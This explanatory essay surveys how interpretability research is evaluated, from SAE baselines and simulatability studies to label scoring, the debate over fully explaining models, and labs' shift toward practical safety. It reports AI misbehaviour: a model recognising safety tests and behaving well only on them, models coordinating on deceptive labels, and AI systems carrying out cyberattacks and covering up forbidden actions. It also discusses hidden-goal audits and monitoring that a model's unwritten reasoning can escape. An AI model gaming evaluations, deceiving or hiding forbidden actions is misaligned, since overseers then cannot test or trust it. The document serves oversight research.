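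Agreement between runs would still be weak evidence if the method also found convincing features in a network that had learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs for trained models on reconstruction and on automated ratings of how interpretable the features were.

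A random network's activations still depend on the words it reads, so a feature can respond reliably to a particular word. Such a feature may deserve a good label without showing anything that the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine comparison and measuring how abstract the features are. A claimed connection could be tested similarly, by running the whole analysis on a random network and checking whether it produces equally convincing links.

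### Benchmarks with known answers

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuits from trained models, where nobody knows the correct circuit. To check whether a method finds the right mechanism, researchers can convert a program directly into a transformer's weights or build a partly artificial model around a known circuit. But these models may be easier to explain than models that learned from ordinary text.

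There are also benchmarks for features, including SAEBench, which evaluates sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and RAVEL, which tests how well methods separate the different things a model represents. A method that did this well could, for example, change which state the model associates with Dallas without changing what else it associates with the city. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests whether SAEs beat random baselines, cites both benchmarks.

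Liu and Chen add pathways to an ordinary trained model, as a compromise between testing on artificial models and testing on trained ones. The correct answer is known only for the pathways they added. They designed three of the four kinds of pathway to be detectable by their own test, and they warn that good scores on those three are not evidence that the test is reliable in practice.

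## Whether people can understand and use the explanations

A connection can pass every test in the last section and still be useless to the person who needs the explanation. For example, nobody would learn much from reading the roughly 100,000 connections in the verb-agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues found.

We can judge how accessible an explanation is by what a reader can do with it, such as predict the model's next answer, find a fault in the model or contest a decision. This depends on the reader. Even a rough hypothesis is useful to a developer, who can test it by rerunning the model with a feature suppressed. An outside auditor often has less access to the model and good reason not to trust the developer's labels, so needs to be able to repeat the analysis. Someone whose loan application was rejected usually can't run the model, and mainly wants to know whether the decision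 was wrong and what would have changed it.

Two EU laws entitle people to explanations of some automated or AI-assisted decisions, but neither says that an explanation must identify the model's internal concepts. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organization makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied this to an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be acceptable to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. Attribution scores alone may not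 provide this, since Bilodeau and colleagues showed that they can be a poor guide to what happens when an input changes. The AI Act of 2024 adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the main elements of the decision. This right was originally due to apply from August 2026, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems.

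### Predicting the model's answers

Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a model's outputs after studying an explanation of it. If $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to input $x_i$ and $\Psi(x_i)$ is the reader's prediction, the score over $n$ new inputs is the share of correct predictions:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\Psi(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

The first concept explanations tested on people explained image models. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) extracted concepts from image classifiers to show people what a model responded to in an image as well as where. On a benchmark of how useful explanations are to people, the concepts helped significantly in two of three scenarios. In the third, neither *CRAFT* nor any existing method helped.

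Studies with people are too expensive for comparing many methods, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini in place of human readers. It had to predict the answers of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. GPT-4o mini first received a list of the most important concepts for each occupation, such as "surgery" and "hospital" for surgeons. In most versions of the test, it then saw some biographies with the classifier's answers. Finally, it predicted the classifier's answers for new biographies, which came without explanations because those could give the answers away. Running 24,560 combinations of settings cost about $7.

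The best method for finding concepts was non-negative matrix factorization, an older technique that builds each activation only by adding parts. Counting ties as half a win, it beat giving no explanation in 65% of comparisons, and SAEs did so in 57%. Two other methods did worse than no explanation. So a list of concepts can confuse a reader, even when the method behind it scores well on other measures.

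The explanations made no detectable difference when the reader could see the occupation names, apparently because GPT-4o mini did the task itself and ignored the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Anyone who knows that Austin is the capital of Texas can likewise predict the model's answer to the Dallas prompt without an explanation. Simulatability is therefore most informative when the model does something the reader would not expect.

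Poché and colleagues got similar rankings with two Gemini models as readers, but acknowledge having no proof that people would rank the methods the same way. Other evidence suggests that people and models agree only partly. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 15 people scored a model's responses using written descriptions of what its training rewards. Their scores correlated at 0.497 with a language model's across 400 judgments.

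### Descriptions that experts liked

An explanation can appeal to experts without helping people make better predictions. Yan, Yu and colleagues tested explanations for both appeal and usefulness in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies a language model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They looked for SAE features that became more or less common in the model's messages during training, then grouped them into hypotheses such as "adopts an imperial persona more often". They also had language models summarize the games and propose hypotheses directly.

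Three developers of the training environment rated 54 hypotheses. They found 85% of the ones from grouped features helpful, compared with 63% for single features and 90% for summaries. The researchers then gave 32 people pairs of passages and asked which came from later in training, first without a hypothesis and then with one. Without a hypothesis, participants were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. These are five of the 18 results:

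| Hypothesis about what changes during training | Source | Accuracy with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Divides the map into spheres of influence more | SAE features | 100% |
| Focuses more on attacking Germany | Summaries | 89% |
| Adopts an imperial persona more | SAE features | 83% |
| Uses foreign languages more | SAE features | 20% |
| Struggles less with the game's software | Summaries | 0% |

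Seven of the 12 hypotheses from features raised accuracy, as did one of the six from summaries. The other 10 lowered it. The individual figures are uncertain because the study collected only 277 responses, but they provide little evidence that experts can tell from reading the descriptions which ones will be useful.

Language models were also a poor substitute for the human participants. When three models did a similar task, 26 of 29 hypotheses from grouped features significantly improved their accuracy. A hypothesis about switching to foreign languages raised the models' accuracy by 34 percentage points, while the similar one in the table lowered people's accuracy by 28. Yan and colleagues note that several of the passages people saw contained no foreign language, so people had nothing to look for in those passages.

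The study tested descriptions of a model's behavior rather than explanations of how the model produced it. A version of Qwen3 played the game, and a different model, Gemma 3 27B, processed the transcripts. The SAE was for Gemma. The results are therefore most relevant to a developer who wants to know what training has changed.

### Interventions for beginners

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gave people without a background in AI research a tool for looking inside a model. The tool shows the logit lens as a grid, with a likely word for each layer and token position. Users can intervene by dragging a cell from one prompt onto another. For example, dragging a cell from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower onto one about the Colosseum can change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

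Before building the tool, the researchers held a workshop on the logit lens for 13 philosophy graduate students. One student gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found "steward" ranked highly in the middle layers, but was unsure how to draw any general conclusion from this. Several students asked for a way to test whether the model used what the lens showed, so the tool includes interventions.

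The main study assigned 61 people to *PatchLens* or to Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to how a transformer's parts fit together. Afterward, they answered 13 questions about how language models work. The *PatchLens* group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers for *PatchLens* to 0.34 more. The study therefore doesn't show which tool teaches more, but it rules out a large advantage for *PatchLens*.

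The *PatchLens* group answered fewer questions correctly than the other group but rated its own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. Of its 32 members, 21 wrote prompts from scratch, compared with one of 29 in the other group, and they found the work less mentally demanding. Beginners can evidently run their own experiments with a suitable interface. But the questions covered language models in general, so the study did not test whether anyone could explain a particular answer from a model or find a fault.

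### How a label gets its score

Readers of an attribution graph or a list of features depend on the features' labels. Since a dictionary can have hundreds of thousands of features, one language model usually writes the labels and another scores them. In a detection test, the scoring model uses a label to predict which passages activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, it uses the label to predict whether the tokens highlighted in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. A label such as "legal documents" could score well on detection but badly on fuzzing if the feature responds only to the word "hereby".

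Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, had three interpretability researchers check labels for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, which had 16,384 features. Each researcher spent about two hours and put between 85 and 106 features into final categories by hand. A classifier then extended these judgments to the rest. By this method, 45% to 51% of the features had good labels. Another 43% to 46% responded to texts too mixed to show a clear pattern. Most of the remaining features had a pattern that the label missed.

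These percentages are rough estimates, because the classifier was much less reliable than the researchers. The team compared both sets of judgments with labels that one member had assigned more slowly, with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison probably exaggerates the classifier's errors, since the tool had selected many of these features for being hard to classify.

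When the team sorted the same features by fixed rules based on automatic scores and similar measures, it wrongly labeled 58% of the features with no clear pattern "well explained". The researchers' judgments, including those their classifiers extended, correctly identified 67% to 87% of such features. A good automatic score is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents a concept a person would recognize.

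Scoring one label at a time can also miss problems such as feature absorption. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. The label for the "state" feature was accurate, and only a comparison of the two features revealed the arbitrary gap in the first. Labels can also influence the people checking them. One researcher read the label "missing", found few examples that seemed to fit, and marked it as inadequate. On a second look, the researcher noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and decided that the label was right.

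*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) argues that most labels describe what the activating texts have in common rather than what the feature represents. It trains a language model to describe the feature from the feature's internal representation. These labels would still need checking, like the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce.

### Concepts without a word

Some labels may fail because people have no word for the concept. Sometimes a phrase can be used instead. English has no word for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", but the phrase is clear enough. The problem is harder when people can't describe a concept even after seeing many examples of it.

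*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. AlphaZero compares many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The researchers searched its activations for directions that distinguished the sequences it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from example positions and then apply it to new ones. They also required that activations from AlphaZero's games represent the concept better than activations from human games do.

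Four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
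| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample is small and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Studying the solutions may also simply have encouraged the players to look for unusual moves. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero positions would have helped test this.

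The grandmasters never received a name or description for any concept. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the black king's defenses just enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and come out ahead. The researchers describe the concept roughly as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but admit that it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. So a person can learn to use a concept without being able to say what it is. That may be enough for playing chess, but not for writing an audit report.

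In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing new words for machine concepts. They argue that familiar labels can mislead. If we call a neuron a "sentiment neuron", we may assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment, while a new word would remind us to check. People could also use the new words in sentences and combine them with other words. As a demonstration, the researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only those words' vectors. One stands for responses that the model itself rates as good, so a user can put it in a prompt and study the responses.

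Hewitt and colleagues argue that using a longer description in ordinary words instead of a new word would be as cumbersome as describing a house every time we wanted to mention one. They acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and say that a useful new word should name something just beyond what people already know.

Some concepts may be too far beyond human understanding for people to learn. The chess study doesn't show how many, because it tested only concepts that another AI had already learned, on some of the best players in the world. The researchers discarded 97.6% of their candidate concepts when they tried teaching them to an earlier version of AlphaZero. People might still be able to learn some of these, since the figure depends on the requirement that the earlier version rarely chose the same moves as the final one. But even after this selection,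 players did not improve on five of the 13 concepts.

Researchers could run a similar test on language models by showing people passages that activate an unnamed feature, then asking them to predict which new passages will activate it. If people succeeded, they would have learned something about the feature even if no label fit it. If they failed after careful teaching, that would be some evidence that they can't grasp the concept, though the feature might also have no coherent pattern to learn.

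### When an AI agent reads first

AI systems now do some of the interpretation. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labeling that researchers would otherwise do by hand. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe an agent that proposes competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts to test them. Its explanations were better than labels written in a single attempt, and it keeps a record of its tests that a person can inspect.

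An explanation can be accessible even if a person sees only an agent's summary of it, as long as they can use and check the summary. A developer could follow up the summary by searching the training data, without reading the descriptions the summary is based on. Researchers also searched the training data to explain Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian.

An auditor has more reason to worry about how the agent produced the summary. The agent may omit or misdescribe an important part of a graph, so the summary can be unfaithful even when the graph is faithful. Kim and colleagues warn that when language models both write and score explanations, their mistakes can go unnoticed, and cite evidence that models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels. An auditor could reduce this risk by repeating the interventions behind a random sample of the agent's claims.

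The rejected loan applicant can't repeat an intervention to check an agent's summary. The summary might say that the model treated a gap in employment as a sign of unreliability, and the applicant could respond that the gap was parental leave. But if the agent had invented the explanation about unreliability, the applicant would be contesting the wrong thing. The summary is useful to the applicant only if someone independent of the bank can check it against the model.

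## Whether full explanations are within reach

People who want to explain a language model may have any of three goals. One is a full account of everything the model computes, which would let us predict what it would do on prompts nobody has tried. Another is a reliable account of one answer, such as how the model got from "Dallas" to "Austin". The third is a detector for one concept, which would show when the model represents, for example, the idea that it is being tested, but not where that representation came from or what it leads to.

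The case for expecting a full account rests on four premises:

1. A model's computation divides into units that people can name.
2. Few connections between those units matter for any one answer.
3. Researchers can check whether a claimed connection is real.
4. AI can do the reading, so the work can cover a whole model.

If the premises about units, connections and checks are true, we can explain single answers. Automated reading might then let us explain enough answers to understand the whole model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and had used AI to label features. Researchers had also traced a few circuits by hand, including the one from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Amodei expected a model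 to contain millions of circuits and wrote that Anthropic was working to automate the search for them.

### Neurons with one main job

Researchers still disagree about what the units are, which is one reason to doubt the premise about units. Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, and SAEs of different sizes divide the same activations differently. Dictionaries may also miss most of what a model represents. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them. Dean Ball's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) quotes Chris Olah's suggestion that a large part of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

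Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. The essay attracted wide attention, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in the commentary *I Can See Everything* (2026). Cammarata had co-written a 2020 paper describing a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which many researchers took as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, and round shapes suppress it.

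Cammarata found similar cases in language models. One neuron responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text, but the addresses and the Bengali turned out to involve "pr" words. Other neurons do have several meanings. Cammarata explains these by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron responds to one meaning at first and later to related ones as well. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

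In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports a comparison with GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of them in 2023 but now thinks, using newer AI tools, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Mowshowitz warns against treating the audits as a like-for-like rise from 1.7% to 90%.

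If Cammarata is right, the neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues studied become more attractive, because they need no error terms and can be about as small as circuits made of SAE features.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). The objection is serious because a broad enough description can fit almost any collection of texts. We could check for this by running a detection test on the descriptions and comparing their scores with those of descriptions written for texts chosen at random from several neurons. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and plans a technical paper. For now, the audit is some evidence that neurons are easier to describe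 than most researchers thought, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

### Neurons in combination

Accurate descriptions of every neuron would still not explain what neurons do together. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and a behavior could depend on much larger groups.

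Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue more generally in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that complex systems resist reduction to mechanisms simple enough for people to understand. If so, a few connections may rarely be enough to explain what a model does. The problem gets worse when a model works as an agent. Nanda, Engels and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that models now generate long texts, use tools and interact over many turns, which makes the algorithm researchers would have to explain much more complex.

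One reply is that an explanation can leave out most of the details and still be useful. Amodei notes that we understand economies, snowflakes and human evolution through general principles without knowing every detail. Likewise, it's useful to know that a model reaches "Austin" partly through the concept of Texas, even if nobody can read the thousands of smaller connections involved.

A summary of the important connections on familiar prompts is enough to explain many single answers, but it isn't a full account of the model. Someone who wants to rule out a dangerous plan needs to know that the connections left out never matter, even on prompts that nobody has tried, and such a summary can't establish this.

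### When the model compensates

Connections are hard to check partly because other parts of a model may compensate when researchers remove one part, which Nanda and colleagues call self-repair. Suppose the Texas features add 4 to the logit of "Austin". When we suppress them, a backup pathway adds 3 more than it did before, so the logit falls by only 1. The experiment makes the Texas features look unimportant, although they added 4 in the original run. We could hold the backup pathway fixed, but only if we knew where it was. Even when no other part compensates, the result may fit several explanations, as Méloux and colleagues showed with tiny networks.

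Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing what an explanation allows people to do. Nanda and colleagues recommend "proxy tasks", which are practical tests with a clear measure of success. For example, one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Amodei describes a similar exercise in which several teams found a planted flaw, some of them using interpretability tools. Another test is to use an explanation to find a minimal change to the prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively.

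These tests can expose an explanation that sounds good but is wrong about what drives the model's behavior. They are less informative about the individual steps, because a team could find a hidden goal from one revealing feature and misunderstand everything else. Researchers can also tune a method too closely to the test. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

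### A crossword with millions of entries

Cammarata's sample of 500 neurons is about 0.16% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the most capable models have millions. People can't examine that many, so a full explanation depends on having AI examine them. AI can already do part of this work. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

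But verbalizers invent details, and nobody can check millions of descriptions by hand. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that an investigator can't trace which part of an activation led to a given description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main findings with other methods, but only had to do so for a few case studies.

Cammarata responds to this problem by comparing interpretability to a crossword. Each answer constrains the ones that cross it, so the work should get easier as researchers fill in more of the model. Larger models also tend to have neurons that respond to a narrower range of inputs, which makes them easier to recognize. Cammarata therefore thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to find only the parts that matter most to us, such as those that contribute to deception.

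If understanding some neurons makes connected ones easier to understand, AI readers could find mistakes by comparing labels. For example, if a neuron labeled "Texas" strongly activates one labeled "French verbs" on ordinary text, at least one of the labels is probably wrong or incomplete. However, this check would often miss vague labels because they rarely contradict each other, whereas a wrong letter in a crossword usually spoils the crossing word. To test whether understanding compounds, AI could label the same neurons with and without access to the labels of connected neurons. If it does, the labels written with access should predict new activations better. Cammarata describes as highly speculative the further claim that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs.

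### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and measured progress mainly by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations from a few features. Nanda and colleagues now regard relying on this measure as a mistake, because they could not tell what a smaller reconstruction error meant for the uses they had in mind.

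In March 2025, the team reported weak results from using SAEs on practical tasks. The researchers had expected classifiers that used only a few SAE features to generalize better to unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. They were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as the fact that models represent whether they know about a person. The team concluded that SAEs did not justify so much of the field's effort and made them a lower priority.

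By December 2025, Nanda and colleagues had given up complete reverse-engineering as their goal and turned to practical safety problems. They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, their own and other people's. The obstacles they cite include self-repair, the complexity of agents, superposition, and the persistent reconstruction errors of learned dictionaries.

Nanda and colleagues illustrate the new approach with an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing safety tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become better at recognizing tests and behaving well on them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They found this direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda and colleagues take this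 as evidence that partial understanding can be enough, though they acknowledge that side effects of such interventions are hard to rule out.

Nanda is more pessimistic in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he sees no realistic way to understand enough for robust guarantees. Robert Wiblin, introducing the interview, describes the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". The December post is more cautious: it calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not rule out success with more time and investment.

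Critics disagreed about what the team got wrong. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and criticized the field for concentrating on one approach for so long. Another commenter worried that researchers who demand a payoff within ten years will miss important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, the research that survives will be the work that improved scores, which may not have produced understanding.

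Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

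Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more problems. Claude and other AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

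DeepMind's change of direction is stronger evidence than Anthropic's that a full explanation is out of reach. Nanda and colleagues cite disappointing results and technical obstacles, along with a wish for work that becomes useful within about ten years. Lindsey's reasons mostly concern urgent safety needs, which could justify the same decision even if a full explanation were achievable in the long run.

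### Matching the evidence to the goal

Much of the disagreement comes from using evidence about one goal to argue about another.

| Goal | What it requires | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full account of a model | All four premises, for the whole model | Cammarata's audit and DeepMind's list of obstacles |
| Reliable account of one answer | Nameable units, few connections and good checks for that answer | Attribution graphs and the interventions that test them |
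| Detector for one concept | A signal that tracks the concept reliably | Probes, steering and DeepMind's SAE results |

SAEs were disappointing detectors in DeepMind's experiments with classifiers. A model's computation may still be divisible into nameable units, since a method can be useful for describing a computation without being the best way to detect a chosen concept. The success with Sonnet 4.5 doesn't bring a full account much closer, because the researchers changed the model's behavior without knowing in detail how it recognized tests or how recognizing them affected its choices.

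Even if the estimates in Cammarata's audit are right, they leave a large gap in a full account. In a model with a million neurons, 3% would be 30,000 neurons that nobody understands. The audit also doesn't show which neurons led to a particular answer. A more relevant figure for that goal comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Models designed to be readable might do better, but Nanda and colleagues see no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable models.

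A detector can be useful without explaining how the model works, but if the problem is rare, it needs a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 conversations involve deception, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 9 deceptive conversations and about 1,000 non-deceptive ones. An investigator would still need a way to tell them apart, such as a reliable account of what the model was doing in each flagged conversation. A detector may also stop working if models come to represent the concept in ways it can't detect.

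### The 2025 forecast

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan that could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. Amodei would "bet strongly" that the field will reach this point within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's nearer goal, according to the essay, is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

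Neither target requires a full account of a model. A doctor can use a scan to find a tumor without understanding every cell, and Amodei's version would need good detectors and a way to discover problems nobody had thought to look for. The forecast could therefore still come true even if the two teams abandoned complete reverse-engineering.

As of December 2026, the 2027 goal looks unlikely to be met on time. Lindsey says researchers urgently need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations. In the auditing test, agents with natural language autoencoders usually failed to find the hidden motive without access to the training data. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) names three approaches that the company currently invests in, all of which measure what models do: fixed tests, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke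 misbehavior. OpenAI's choices are only indirect evidence about Anthropic's methods, but we would expect a developer to use a reliable internal scan if one were available.

Interpretability has still progressed since Amodei wrote the essay. The essay's main example of a practical test was an exercise with a planted flaw, whereas interpretability researchers have since helped investigate Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 before release. It remains hard to say how close researchers are to detecting "most" problems, because nobody can count the ones that every method has missed.

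The forecast for 2030 to 2035 is still open, and it probably depends heavily on how good AI becomes at interpreting other models. Cammarata's work on GPT-2 XL suggests that newer AI tools already help considerably. But if more capable models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, there will be more to find inside them.
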